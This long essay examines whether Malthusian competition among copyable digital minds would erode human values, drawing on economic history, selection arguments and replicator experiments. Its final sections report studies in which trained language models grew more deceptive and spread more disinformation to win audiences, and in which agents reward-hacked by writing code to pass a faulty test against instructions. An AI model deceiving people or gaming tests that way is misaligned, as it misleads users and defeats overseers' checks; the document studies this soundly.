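Some critics of the Malthusian account use urbanisation as evidence against it. DeLong (2026) quotes one who argues that the share of Europeans living in towns rose and fell for three thousand years without settling at a level consistent with subsistence. DeLong objects that the argument relies on guesses about town populations and assumes that urbanisation tracks living standards. Ashraf and Galor reject that assumption because a denser population may build more towns without being richer.

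### How people left the trap

English productivity began to grow around 1600, by about 2 per cent per decade at first and about 5 per cent after 1810. Population growth initially absorbed much of the gain, and real wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800. Wages rose after 1800, even though the population grew from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860.

Bouscasse and colleagues attribute this largely to coal. Steam engines replaced the muscle power of people and animals, who had to be fed from the land. By their estimate, the weight of land in production fell from 0.54 before 1760 to 0.29 in 1860, so extra workers no longer lowered wages as much. They calculate that by then, productivity growth of 6 per cent per decade would have raised wages 19-fold in the long run, even if population growth had kept responding to income as before.

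People then began to have fewer children. In the *demographic transition*, as *Two universal pathways in demographic transition* describes it, death rates fall first and the population grows quickly. Birth rates fall later, in many countries to fewer than two children per woman, and some populations have begun to shrink. Higher incomes once led to slightly more births, but from the late nineteenth century they were associated with fewer. *Population decline* calls this stage paradoxical because births fall even though resources could sustain a growing population.

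Researchers still disagree about what causes fertility to decline. *Forecasting Africa's fertility decline by female education groups* lists three competing explanations, which are changes in how people think, changes in their economic circumstances, and family planning programmes. All three may work together. The demographer Ansley Coale argued in 1973 that births fall permanently only once couples think they can decide how many children to have.

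### Whether copies could leave the same way

Coal gave the English economy room to grow, and a new source of energy could do the same for an economy of digital minds. How long that room lasts would depend on how fast their population grows. Suppose a discovery lets the economy support a thousand times as many minds. The population would take about 700 years to reach the new limit if it grew at the rate England's did between 1740 and 1860, but only ten years if it doubled every year.

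Most of the reasons people have fewer children apply poorly to copies. According to *Health Transitions and the Rise of Modern Contraceptive Prevalence*, birth rates fall only after death rates have fallen. One common explanation is that parents who expect their children to survive need fewer births to reach the family size they want. But someone who makes a copy to fill a job isn't doing so to insure against its death, and a stored backup would be cheaper insurance.

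As schooling became more valuable, parents had a reason to raise fewer children and spend more on each, and *Demographic, epidemiological, and health transitions* includes this investment among the possible causes of the demographic transition. Education may have the opposite effect among digital minds, because a copy gets its original's education without further spending. The more valuable a skill is, the stronger the reason to copy the mind that has it. A lineage could spend its income on running one mind faster instead of running more minds, but a mind at double speed needs roughly as much hardware as two, so this would do little to relieve the pressure on resources.

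Women's growing economic power probably also contributed to falling birth rates, partly because bearing and raising children takes time away from other work. Copying a digital mind takes minutes and need not take anyone away from other work.

The cause of falling birth rates that best applies to digital minds is the wish for a different kind of life. Digital minds could value independence or self-realisation as much as people do, and they would meet Coale's condition from the start, since copying is deliberate. But this wish would limit their numbers only if they were nearly unanimous and controlled their own copying, which minds that belong to someone else may not. Human birth rates fell because most couples wanted small families, and the couples who wanted large ones could not make up the difference quickly. In Hanson's example, by contrast, one lawyer in a thousand who is willing to be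 copied is enough to supply the whole market.

Restraint in copying would affect how long minds live as well as what they earn. In a stable population births equal deaths, so life expectancy is the inverse of the birth rate. *The Logic of the Malthusian* calculates that if pre-industrial populations had had the fertility of modern Niger, their life expectancy would have been below 20 years. The same arithmetic applies to digital minds once all the hardware is in use, so if they make one copy a month on average, they last an average of one month.

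### Prosperity as a disequilibrium

Bostrom argues that humanity's present wealth is an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that people's inherited desires do not match the behaviour that would now leave the most descendants. A man who wanted as many children as possible would donate to every sperm bank that accepted him. Few men do, because people evolved a desire for sex and a fondness for children, which for most of history were enough to produce offspring. Contraception now lets people have sex without having children. Bostrom expects that if technology and society stayed as they are, people would eventually evolve a direct desire for many descendants or a strong dislike of birth control.

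Culture could raise birth rates sooner than genes could. Bostrom's example is the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control and sees large families as a sign of divine blessing. Research from 1953 found that the average Hutterite woman had nine children. If all the children survived and stayed in the sect, and a generation lasted 25 years, the group would double about every twelve years.

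That calculation assumes that children live as their parents did. A sect whose couples have six children each does not grow if two-thirds of the children leave. In the Hear This Idea interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, the researcher Guive Assadi mentions the common argument that groups such as the Amish must eventually make up a large part of the population, but he calls the question open and recommends a paper that disputes the argument. The paper's title states its conclusion that transmission between generations is not sufficient for long-term population growth. Human evidence therefore gives only modest support to the idea that groups with large families must eventually predominate. The objection is weaker for digital minds, because a new copy starts with exactly the same attitude to copying as its original.

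In a 2016 Econlib review of *The Age of Em*, the economist Bryan Caplan calls the Malthusian model "a colossal failure for centuries" when applied to biological humans, but thinks it applies once people can copy minds like software. One reader replied that three centuries was not a very impressive stretch of history. The model does fit England before 1600 rather well, which supports the reader's point, but Caplan is right that it failed as a forecast.

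### Farming as a change nobody chose

Competition can also transform a way of life without anyone wanting the result. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the rise of agriculture as the main historical example. Farming yields more food from a given area than hunting and gathering, so farmers could support larger populations. When farmers expanded and fought foragers for land, the farmers tended to win. The foragers moved away, died or took up farming, and after thousands of years nearly everyone farmed.

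Early farmers were also more malnourished and diseased than foragers, so Assadi doubts that most people would have chosen the change to farming. Jared Diamond called agriculture the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi argues that it was not really a mistake, because nobody was in a position to make the decision. Each group could only farm or lose its land to people who farmed.

This account claims that farming spread by competition and that people would have preferred not to farm. The evidence for the first claim is stronger. Assadi bases it on a 1991 genetic study but calls it only a plausible reading of the results. In the Hear This Idea interview, Assadi adds that some people think recent work on ancient DNA supports it. DNA can show whether farmers' descendants replaced foragers, but not whether the foragers would have refused to farm if left in peace. The evidence that farming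 worsened health comes from reviews published in 1995 and 2009. It makes farming look like a poor choice, though early farmers may have valued stored food or a settled home enough to accept worse health. Assadi concedes in the interview that no memoirs survive from the period and that the example may be wrong.

If Assadi is right, foragers lost their way of life to farming neighbours who lived worse but could feed more fighters. A lineage of digital minds that insists on leisure could lose its place to a more numerous rival in the same way. But digital minds might be able to agree on limits, whereas the foragers had no means of doing so across a continent.

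Assadi suspects that modern prosperity is temporary, partly for the familiar reason that growth in income per head must eventually end. The other reason is that technology now changes too fast for competition to eliminate inefficient but pleasant customs, because the conditions that would put them at a disadvantage do not last long enough. If technology stopped changing, competition would have time to eliminate them.

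Farming societies probably lived near a Malthusian equilibrium for thousands of years, although good wage data cover only the last few centuries. They eventually escaped without a world government or any agreement to limit births, so low wages and a population at its resource limit are not enough to make that equilibrium permanent. But the escape began while technology still had enormous room to improve, and human populations could not grow a thousandfold in ten years. Every historical population had at least one of these advantages, so England's escape is weak evidence that digital minds could escape too.

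## Selection arguments about which values would spread

Farming spread because farmers became more numerous than foragers, whether or not anyone preferred to farm. Values could spread among digital minds in the same way. For that to happen, minds must differ in their values, copies must tend to share the values of their originals, and minds with some values must multiply faster than minds with others.

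Selection would spread a value such as a taste for hard work only if copies inherit it and minds that have it multiply faster than minds that don't. Digital minds differ most from humans in how they inherit. Because a copy starts with everything in its original's mind, even a conviction that the original reached last week can pass to a million copies.

### What copying would select for

Like Bostrom, Hanson thought that people's evolved desires no longer fit their surroundings, and he expected the mismatch to be temporary. The past few centuries of growing wealth span only about a dozen human generations, which has given selection little time to adjust those desires. Uploads could go through a dozen generations of copying before their surroundings changed much. Hanson also expected culture to interfere less with values that pass directly from original to copy.

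Selection would start with differences that already exist among uploads. The few who accept the lowest wage would soon supply nearly all the new copies, even if nobody changed their values.

Hanson adds in a footnote that the wage here is pay per product, not per hour. A fast lawyer who wants 60 a day and drafts three contracts costs 20 per contract, which undercuts a slow lawyer who wants 30 a day and drafts one. A more able worker can therefore afford some comfort until someone equally able asks for less.

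Once copies of the hardiest uploads fill the market, further change requires new values. Hanson thought the speed of that change would depend on how far people's values drift with age or adjust to extreme circumstances. Investors could speed this up by lending only to capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", whom they would expect to repay, instead of waiting for the market to bankrupt the rest. Experimenters could also drug or even torture a copy, then restart from the saved original and try again until they got the values they wanted. Hanson did not advocate such experiments and suspected they would be unnecessary, because human values are already varied and flexible enough. He noted that identical twins who live together differ more than twins who grow up apart, and guessed that a member of a million-copy family would try even harder to be different. If so, a lineage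 would keep producing the variation that selection needs.

Copies cost money, so the lineage that grows fastest in the long run is the one that earns the highest return on everything it spends, including leisure. Hanson therefore did not expect selection to make uploads as poor as possible. If one lineage spends 100 on each worker and earns 110, its return is 10 per cent. If another spends 10 more per worker on rest and earns 125 because its workers make fewer mistakes, its return is 13.6 per cent. Spending a further 5 on music that did nothing for the work would reduce that return to 8.7 per cent. In this example, selection favors the lineage that provides rest but not music, even over one that provides neither. A lineage that copies itself indiscriminately because it likes having many copies is more numerous at first, but it eventually loses because many of its copies earn less than they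 cost.

Selection might also change attitudes to death. Suppose a venture needs 100 copies at a cost of 1 each. Ninety run out of money and are evicted from their hardware, while the other ten bring in 20 each, so the lineage doubles its money. Many people would refuse because they would regard the ninety evictions as deaths. Others might regard an eviction as no worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much, and Hanson expected their attitude to spread. Recklessness would still be a disadvantage, because a lineage whose copies all bet on the same event could lose everything at once. According to Hanson, selection favours values roughly logarithmic in the returns from each short period. On a logarithmic scale, a doubling gains as much as a halving loses, and no prize makes up for a chance of total ruin.

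This account is strongest where it describes existing people being sorted by the wage they will accept, because that requires only differences that anyone can observe today. It is much harder to predict which values would eventually result. Assadi suggests that digital minds might evolve more joy in their work or more fear of underperforming. Either could make a good worker, so we cannot infer how a trait feels from the fact that it raises productivity.

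### Losing everything or losing ground

Bostrom calls one of his two dystopias "All-Work-And-No-Fun". People enjoy humour, love, games, art, dancing, conversation, friendship and parenting for their own sake because enjoying them was adaptive in the past, and Bostrom asks why we should be confident that it will stay adaptive. Perhaps the fittest way of life in future will be "non-stop high-intensity drudgery", devoted to improving the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. The workers might all be conscious, but their world would have lost most of what makes life worth living.

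Bostrom calls minds that stay conscious and keep such interests *eudaemonic agents*. They could lose to harder-working rivals in the ordinary biological sense, dying out as the rivals gradually take over their resources, or they could survive forever but keep shrinking as a share of the whole. Hanson seems to have had this milder fate in mind when he told readers who did not want many copies of themselves to get used to leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage".

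The outcome depends largely on property. Bostrom doubts that eudaemonic agents could hold on to theirs indefinitely. Powerful rivals could rob them in a coup or a series of small assaults, or persuade governments to pass laws that favour the rivals. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but they would be less productive, so Bostrom expects them to lose more than they gained. Even perfectly enforced property rights would protect only what they already own. Rivals would still claim most of the unclaimed resources, which Bostrom considers a disaster because eudaemonic agents would have put those resources to better use.

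Minds might give up leisure long before anyone overtook them. Bostrom argues that a whole power, such as a state or alliance, may cut back on leisure while it is still ahead if it foresees losing to a less fun-loving rival. Lenders could have the same effect on a single lineage. If a lender expects the lineage to lose customers in ten years, it may refuse a twenty-year loan today unless the lineage agrees to work more. Values need not change in such a case, since minds may give up music out of fear while still loving it as much as ever.

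### How quickly a small disadvantage adds up

Suppose two lineages start with equal wealth, and each earns 10 per cent per period, compounded continuously. One reinvests everything. The other spends a twentieth of its return on music, so it grows by 9.5 per cent. The ratio of their sizes after t periods is

e^(0.10t) / e^(0.095t) = e^(0.005t).

The ratio reaches 2 after about 140 periods and 100 after about 920.

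| Periods | Growth of the lineage without music | Growth of the lineage with music | Ratio | Music lovers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 139 | about 1 million | about 500,000 | 2 to 1 | 33% |
| 461 | 10^20 | 10^19 | 10 to 1 | 9% |
| 921 | 10^40 | 10^38 | 100 to 1 | 1% |

The lineage without music must double twenty times, growing more than a million-fold, to become twice as large as its rival. By then the music lovers' resources have grown half a million-fold, and they still hold a third of the total. To reach a ratio of 100 to 1, the faster lineage must double about 133 times. If it began as a single mind on Earth, each copy would then have only about 10^10 of the planet's atoms, while a human brain contains about 10^26. Physical limits would therefore stop the expansion long before such a small difference in growth made the music lovers negligible.

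A large difference in growth rates matters much sooner. If the music lovers grew by only 5 per cent per period, they would be behind by 1,000 to 1 by the time their rivals had grown a million-fold. So the outcome depends on how much enjoyment slows growth and how long the expansion lasts.

Selection can continue after growth has stopped. Suppose the two lineages have filled the available hardware at a ratio of 2 to 1. If each keeps its own machines and can replace them as they wear out, the ratio can stay there. But if they bid against each other for every replacement, the lineage with more to reinvest keeps gaining. At the same rate, the ratio would reach 100 to 1 after about 780 more periods, and this time the music lovers would also shrink in absolute numbers.

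Hanson's essay *Long Views Are Competitive* gives an everyday example of this arithmetic. A firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals will almost certainly survive the next year, but is less likely to survive for decades. Hanson concludes that people who care about the distant future should worry more about competition than others do. He complains that most of them instead debate what they want and assume that someone will bring competition under control.

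### Competing first and enjoying later

The main reply is that the music lovers could put off spending on music and reinvest everything for 920 periods. They would then still have half of all wealth, instead of 1 per cent, and could listen as much as they liked.

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave this idea its usual name in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an AI that does not share human values could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures about as much *flexible influence*, meaning influence useful for many different goals. If humans control 99 per cent of resources and the AI controls 1 per cent, the humans can divide into 99 coalitions of the AI's size, each doing what the AI does, and should expect to keep about 99 per cent. The name comes from game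 theory, and "stealing" a strategy here only means imitating it.

In a standard illustration, a mind that wants to fill the universe with paperclips needs energy, factories and protection from attack, as does a mind that wants to fill it with happy people. The two can behave identically until they have gathered their resources, and their values make a difference only afterwards. Christiano offered the assumption as a premise for other arguments and discussed ways it might fail.

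Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, examines an earlier argument by Christiano that selection favours patience, whatever a mind's goals are. Patient investors earn higher returns. Parents who care about the future may have more children, and political movements that care about the next century work to shape it instead of seeking immediate victories. On this argument, history seems to favour selfishness because animals, and to a large extent humans, follow short-term drives. A creature with a drive to help others does so immediately and at its own expense, while one with a drive for power accumulates it. A mind that plans ahead can see that it needs power to help others later, so kindness need not put it at a disadvantage.

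Tomasik finds it plausible that this would keep altruism from disappearing altogether. But much of today's altruism comes from feelings that people act on without any long-run plan, and Tomasik expects selection to remove much of it. Patience also doesn't especially favour altruists. An egoist who expects to live for billions of years has just as much reason to plan ahead, and corporations and states are already fairly strategic. Tomasik guesses that the balance between egoists and altruists in the far future might resemble the balance among powerful people now, although the particular values would be very different. That seems a reasonable starting point for human elites but gives little guidance about minds that others have selected for usefulness.

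A more basic problem with the reply is that the time for enjoyment may never come. If rivals are still competing after 920 periods, a lineage that starts spending on music then will lose ground just as it would have at the beginning. Waiting helps only if the competition ends or if owners can keep what they have without growing. Otherwise, a lineage could postpone enjoyment forever and be indistinguishable from one that never wanted any.

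Patience may also be worthless for goals that must be met soon. In the comments on Christiano's essay, Wei Dai points out that imitating a rival preserves influence, but that this helps people only if they can later turn the influence into what they value. For example, someone who wants to save a particular forest cannot do so with money that arrives after the forest is gone.

Preserving eudaemonic agents also faces a free-rider problem. Bostrom imagines a million people who all want such agents to exist in the distant future. Each knows that their own contribution will make almost no difference, so each spends the money on something else, and the eudaemonic agents disappear. All of them would have preferred that everyone set aside part of their wealth, but nobody had a reason to do so alone.

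### Whether exact copying would stop evolution

The patient lineage must also still want music when the time comes. In biology, copying errors constantly produce new variants, but software can avoid nearly all such errors. A lineage could check several times that a copy is identical to the original before running it. Bostrom adds that engineers could encrypt the control system of a self-copying machine so that almost any random change would destroy the machine, leaving almost no mutants for selection to act on.

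Assadi lists further reasons why advanced AI systems might keep their goals. They need not age or die, so no new generation has to take over with ideas of its own. They can store detailed information about their values with error correction, whereas humans have to rely on writing. If their goals drift anyway, someone may be able to reset them to an earlier state. Bostrom similarly suggests that an upload that wants to add a new ability could first copy itself and give the copy authority to undo the change if it made things worse.

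But minds would still change as they learned and added abilities, and Bostrom doubts that even an advanced civilisation could predict all the effects. Uploads might also exchange parts of their minds. A language module from one mind could work well with a planning module from another, but the combined mind might want something that neither original wanted. Bostrom thinks a society might have to ban all experiment, enhancement and reorganisation to rule out such changes in values, and he finds the resulting stagnation undesirable in itself.

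Rare changes can matter when there are many minds. Suppose each new copy has a one in a million chance of someday losing interest in everything except growth. By the time a lineage has grown from one mind to a million, the chance that at least one copy has done so is more than 60 per cent. If that copy can reproduce freely, its descendants start to spread, though slowly if their advantage is small. At the growth rates in the table, a variant that starts as one in a million needs about 2,760 periods to become as numerous as the original type.

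Values could disappear even if the agents that hold them multiply as fast as the others. Bostrom notes that if eudaemonic agents occasionally turn into something else, an equal number must change back to keep their share of the population steady. If one in a thousand changes in each period and none changes back, their share halves in about 690 periods.

Resetting would prevent much of this. A lineage that restores its workers from the same saved original every month keeps its values, but it loses whatever the workers learned that month. It could try to save the skills and discard the changes in values, but it would have to tell them apart. For routine work the loss may be trivial, so exact copying could well freeze the values of minds that do the same job every day. It offers much less protection to minds that invent things, negotiate or run organisations, whose values matter most to where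 the economy goes.

### Disadvantages that imitation does not remove

Carlsmith lists several ways in which good values might lose even to rivals that are no more intelligent. The hardest case is the power maximiser, which never has to stop growing, whereas a paperclip maximiser must at some point stop and make paperclips. A power maximiser would burn nearly all of a region's resources to reach the next region slightly sooner, which makes no sense for anyone who wants to use the first region for something.

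Moral constraints may also be a handicap, since a mind that refuses to lie or steal has fewer strategies than one that does not. Sometimes the most effective strategy may be what a good mind wants to prevent. For example, if workers produce most when they are miserable, a lineage that cares about their welfare cannot copy its rivals' methods without compromising its values.

Some good minds would have vulnerable dependants, such as biological humans. The effect on a lineage's share of wealth depends on whether the cost of care grows with the lineage. Suppose a lineage owns 1,000, earns 10 per cent per period, and spends 10 per period on looking after a fixed number of people. It can set aside 100 to cover that cost forever, and the remaining 900 grows as fast as anyone's wealth. Its final share is a tenth smaller than it would otherwise have been, but does not keep falling. By contrast, a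 moral rule that always lowers growth by half a percentage point has the compounding effect shown in the table. Dependants can still be a serious weakness because a rival can threaten them, and wealth alone does not make them less fragile.

Carlsmith also mentions that preventing value drift can slow a lineage's spread. A rival that doesn't care what its descendants want can spread sooner than a lineage that tests every new copy for loyalty and delays any improvement it does not fully understand. Incautious minds have a similar advantage because they do not stop to ask whether they would regret a strategy if they thought about it. Some values may also spread without any copying because it is easier to persuade others to adopt them.

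Christiano acknowledges in the comments that people might hand their resources to an AI that does not share their values because this "seemed like a good idea at the time". That AI's values would then gain influence even though humans could have competed successfully. Wei Dai's most serious objection is that an AI that faithfully follows its user's wishes, including the mistaken ones, will do worse than an AI that is free to pursue its own goal. People also cannot imitate a rival's strategy if they cannot understand it. Christiano's answer is that users need not give detailed business instructions. They can tell the AI to acquire flexible influence on their behalf and to keep them in control of it. This seems a good answer to the problem of strategy, but it assumes that the AI understands what remaining in control means and that its users do not later give the influence away.

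Christiano and Wei Dai also disagree about how much an initial disadvantage matters. If humans care less than AI systems do about the distant future, Christiano expects the AI systems to gain a one-time advantage, after which imitation works as before. Wei Dai replies that even this could make humanity lose much of the universe's potential value. Both can be right, because a one-time loss could be very large without leading to extinction.

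Carlsmith's list undermines the general claim that values make no difference to success until resources have been acquired, but it does not prove that good values lose. He admits that he can pick whichever rival would beat them, and it would be very surprising if no possible set of values had an advantage. Such a rival may never arise, or may have weaknesses of its own. Competitors also need not form a single ranking, since one strategy can beat another, lose to a third, and do well or badly depending on where they meet. Each advantage needs its own estimate, and nobody has made one for most of them.

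### Whether competition breeds cooperation

Competition may threaten human values, but it also produced the humans who hold them. Millidge builds a more hopeful argument on this fact in a December 2025 talk, which also appeared as *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026).

Plankton live under intense Malthusian competition in a largely uniform ocean, yet no single species has replaced all the others. Millidge gives several reasons. An organism has limited energy, so it cannot be best at everything, and putting more energy into any one ability brings diminishing returns. Each species also creates opportunities for others, such as those that eat it. When one species becomes very common, the others gain more by specialising against it, which reduces its advantage, an effect biologists call *frequency-dependent selection*.

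In a labour market of digital minds, the price of contract work would fall as copies of one contract lawyer multiplied, and it would become more profitable to copy someone else for other work. This would protect a variety of skills but do less to protect a variety of values, since the most copied lawyer, engineer and accountant could all care about nothing but work.

Millidge argues that competition favours values that support cooperation, because a group that works together can defeat individuals who fight alone. Affection and friendship secure help when someone is in trouble. Anger leads people to punish cheats, and envy makes them resist anyone who becomes too powerful. Play and curiosity help a creature explore. Many other mammals seem to have versions of these drives, which suggests that they are not unique to humans. On this view, ideas such as honour, justice and liberalism are cultural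 ways to hold larger groups together, and a society of AIs might invent something like them.

Repeated dealing can favor honesty if the victim of a cheat can retaliate. Suppose two lineages each gain 3 from an honest deal. If one cheats, it gains 5 and the other gets nothing, and if both cheat, each gets 1. In a single deal, a lineage does better by cheating. Now suppose they expect to deal ten times, and the victim of a cheat never deals honestly with the cheater again. Honesty brings in 30, while cheating from the start brings in 5 once and 1 nine times, or 14 in total. But if one lineage controls the other's electricity and can force it to keep dealing honestly, the stronger one can cheat every time and collect 50.

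Millidge accordingly lists roughly equal power as one condition for cooperative values. Minds must also be able to benefit from one another, remember who cheated, and communicate. There must be some cheating to guard against, since many human values exist to discourage it. And it must be demanding for minds to calculate the consequences of each action. People follow rules such as "do not steal" partly because they cannot work out what each theft would lead to, whereas a sufficiently powerful mind could calculate every time whether it would gain by stealing.

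Some of these conditions may hold better for digital minds than for humans. Digital minds could have better memories, exchange thoughts directly, and inspect each other's code for signs of deception. They might also merge, each contributing its goals to a larger mind. Millidge notes that a mind has no reason to join a merger whose goals it does not share, so the merged minds that grow largest may be those whose values appeal to many others. Parts of a merged mind could still begin to reproduce for their own benefit, as cancer cells do in a body, and selection would then resume inside it.

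Unequal growth can also destroy the balance of power that cooperation requires. Millidge points out that being more powerful than anybody else is very different from being more powerful than everybody else together. If one of 100 equally wealthy lineages grows at a continuously compounded rate of 10 per cent per period and the rest at 9.5 per cent, it soon becomes the richest but takes about 920 periods to outweigh the other 99 combined. Until then, the others can unite to restrain it if they notice the danger and trust one another.

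Bostrom also thinks that alliances could save eudaemonic agents. Unlike plant species competing for the same ground, minds can make deals, and advanced minds might be able to prove that they will never change sides. In a war over resources, a coalition might offer eudaemonic agents permanent protection in return for their support. Those who joined the winning side would be safe, but others might have joined the losing side, and everyone would have suffered losses in the war.

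Several readers of Millidge's talk objected that cooperation is not the same as the values people hope to preserve. Corporations keep agreements and guard their reputations, but a world of only corporations would have nobody in it to benefit. One reader distinguished people who care about a friend for the friend's own sake from people who are friendly only as long as it benefits them. The difference may not show while both sides are useful to each other, and competition between clever minds gives no obvious reason for the caring kind to win. Humans evolved real affection perhaps because their ancestors could not calculate the benefits of friendship case by case, and digital minds may not have that limitation.

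Millidge mostly agreed with a reader who argued that no natural force reliably produces goodness. In Millidge's view, competition can produce it, and did so in human evolution, but this depends on the circumstances, and the resulting cooperation might exclude humans. This weaker claim is well supported. It refutes the view that Malthusian competition must always destroy everything of value, but does not show that competition among digital minds would preserve what is valuable.

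The exclusion of the weak is the most worrying part. Tomasik expects powerful agents to keep helping those who can help them back, but doubts that compassion for the powerless would last. Another reader of Millidge's talk observed that humans developed kindness mainly among people of similar power, and that their treatment of other animals is not encouraging. Many digital minds could be among the powerless. A new copy with no savings, which can lose its hardware whenever the owner finds a cheaper worker, has very little means of rewarding kindness or punishing unkindness.

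## Experiments with replicators and competing AI agents

Nobody has tested the whole scenario, because that would require digital minds that pay for their own hardware and decide when to copy themselves, and none exist yet. Parts of it are easier to test. For decades, biologists and programmers have watched simple replicators compete, and researchers have recently run similar experiments with language models. The results show how selection acts on real populations, without relying on assumed growth rates.

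### What replicators throw away

In the 1960s the biologist Sol Spiegelman and colleagues put the RNA of Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, into a test tube with chemical building blocks and the enzyme that copies it. After each round of copying they moved a small sample to a fresh tube with the same ingredients, so molecules that copied faster made up more of every sample. Shorter chains take less time to copy, and Mills et al., who reported the work in 1967, expected the RNA to lose any stretch it could do without. By the 74th transfer it had lost 83 per cent of its genome. (The lengths that *Viruses and Evolution* gives, 4,217 nucleotides at the start and 218 at the end, would mean a loss of 95 per cent, but the original paper is the better authority.)

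According to the review *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, the final RNA had lost all three of its original genes but kept the sequence the enzyme uses to recognise what to copy. *Protein engineering* reports that the RNA multiplied 15 times faster than its ancestor.

The RNA lost nearly everything that had made it a virus. This looks like a small-scale example of the selection claim, but the experimenters had made those genes useless by supplying the enzyme themselves and removing the need to infect a cell. When they added a little ethidium bromide, which hinders copying, the RNA gained three mutations within 25 rounds and became more resistant to it.

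The biologist Thomas Ray saw a similar loss in Tierra, a computer world he built around 1990, where small programs competed for memory and processor time. The ancestor was 80 instructions long. Soon there were 45-instruction programs that had lost the code for copying and used their neighbours' code instead. These parasites could not take over, because they needed hosts. Resistant hosts then evolved, followed by hosts that diverted the parasites' processor time to their own copying.

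RNA behaves in much the same way when it has to carry the gene for its own copying enzyme. *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution* explains that some molecules inevitably lose that gene and become parasites, which threaten to bring the whole system down. The hosts still need the gene, which was only a burden in Spiegelman's experiment. Dividing the mixture into small compartments lets hosts survive by limiting the parasites' spread. In a long experiment of this kind, reported in *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network*, Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi (2022) found that a single RNA diversified into several host and parasite lineages that coexisted.

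Selection can also make programs more complex. In Avida, a later computer world, Richard Lenski and colleagues (2003) started with programs that could only copy themselves, and gave extra processor time to any that performed logical operations on numbers. In 23 of 50 runs, programs evolved the most complex of the rewarded operations. That operation never evolved in another 50 runs where it was the only one rewarded, so the intermediate steps had to be rewarded too.

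Taken together, these experiments support the claim that replicators lose traits that use resources without helping them survive or reproduce in their environment, which is narrower than the claim that competition strips everything away. What a digital mind loses would therefore depend heavily on its surroundings. If an owner finds a copy's customers, protects it from attack and decides when to duplicate it, the copy is in a position rather like that of Spiegelman's RNA. It could lose the judgement and self-respect that an independent mind would need and still be copied.

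The RNA experiments may also make shedding unused traits look too easy. Deleting a gene that an RNA molecule no longer uses does no harm, but nobody knows whether deleting a mind's love of music would damage its work.

### A market that breeds agents

The experiment closest to the scenario is *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), which tested populations of 20 language model agents on arithmetic with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for every answer. A new agent replaced any agent whose balance fell below zero, using a reworded copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.

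In one market, agents lost 500 units for each wrong answer. In the other, they lost nothing for wrong answers but 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. The agents had no memory and were never shown the rules or their own results, so they could not plan or scheme. The model that reworded the prompts wasn't shown the rules either.

| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
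|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market that fined errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Market that charged for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No market, random removal | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The payment rules made the pressure strong. When errors were fined, an agent gained 100 for a right answer and lost 400 for a wrong one, so it had to be right 80 per cent of the time to break even. An agent that was right 37 per cent of the time lost about 215 per round and could expect to last about five rounds. In the token market, the average agent was still losing money at the end, spending 160 to earn 100.

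Prompts in the token market drifted towards phrases such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten token-market runs, the whole final population descended from one founding agent, which never happened when removal was random. Hanson predicted a similar outcome on a larger scale, with copies of a few people filling whole trades.

The collapse in accuracy is the most interesting result because the token market put no price on accuracy. A model that writes out its working uses more tokens and gets more answers right, so selection for short answers also selected for wrong ones. Digital minds could lose enjoyment or consciousness in the same indirect way if either is linked to something that costs money, or keep it if it is linked to something that sells. Knowing what the market pays for is therefore not enough to predict which will happen.

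Accuracy also rose under random removal. This may be chance, since there were only ten runs, but perhaps the model that reworded the prompts tended to make them more elaborate. If so, selection in the token market overcame that tendency.

Pilgrim and colleagues designed the market to produce evolution, so their experiment cannot show how often evolution would happen without such a design. The agents inherited a short text, not a mind, and never traded with one another. Their customers paid for wrong answers without checking them. Customers who checked would have stopped the collapse, so the result applies best to work that is hard to verify.

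### Winning over an audience

Competition can also change a model through training. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Each model wrote competing versions for each product, candidate or news story, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version the majority preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each version.

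"Moloch's Bargain" reports that a 6.3 per cent rise in sales came with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing, a 4.9 per cent gain in votes with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, and a 7.5 per cent rise in engagement with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. The models did this even though they were instructed to stay truthful.

These figures make the results sound more dramatic than they are. The gains are percentage points above an even split in contests against the untrained model. The rises in deception are relative, and most started from a low base. Deceptive pitches rose from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent of all pitches, and disinformation in posts rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent. The figures for sales and elections also pair a gain from one training run with a rise in deception from another. The Llama model that gained 6.3 points in sales became only 5.7 per cent more deceptive, while the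 14.0 per cent rise came from a version that gained 5.9 points. In elections, the gain comes from Llama and the rise in disinformation from Qwen.

Harmful content increased in nine of the ten comparisons that El and Zou highlight, so the effect is probably real. But it's not clear that deception won the contests. One version of Qwen became 57 per cent more deceptive in its sales pitches and gained only 0.08 points. Llama's posts became more engaging while their disinformation fell from 7.78 per cent to 5.53 per cent with the second training method. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 choices, so the simulated audience was at least somewhat realistic.

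The experiment suggests that customers' preferences can gradually make digital minds less honest without anyone asking for lies. It is weaker evidence about where such a process would stop, because each model went through its training data only once.

### Habits that spread without copying

Agents may also pick up bad habits from one another without training or bankruptcy. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents on programming problems. Each problem had one faulty test that correct code would fail. Agents could honestly report the fault or accept the failure, or they could cheat by writing code just to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

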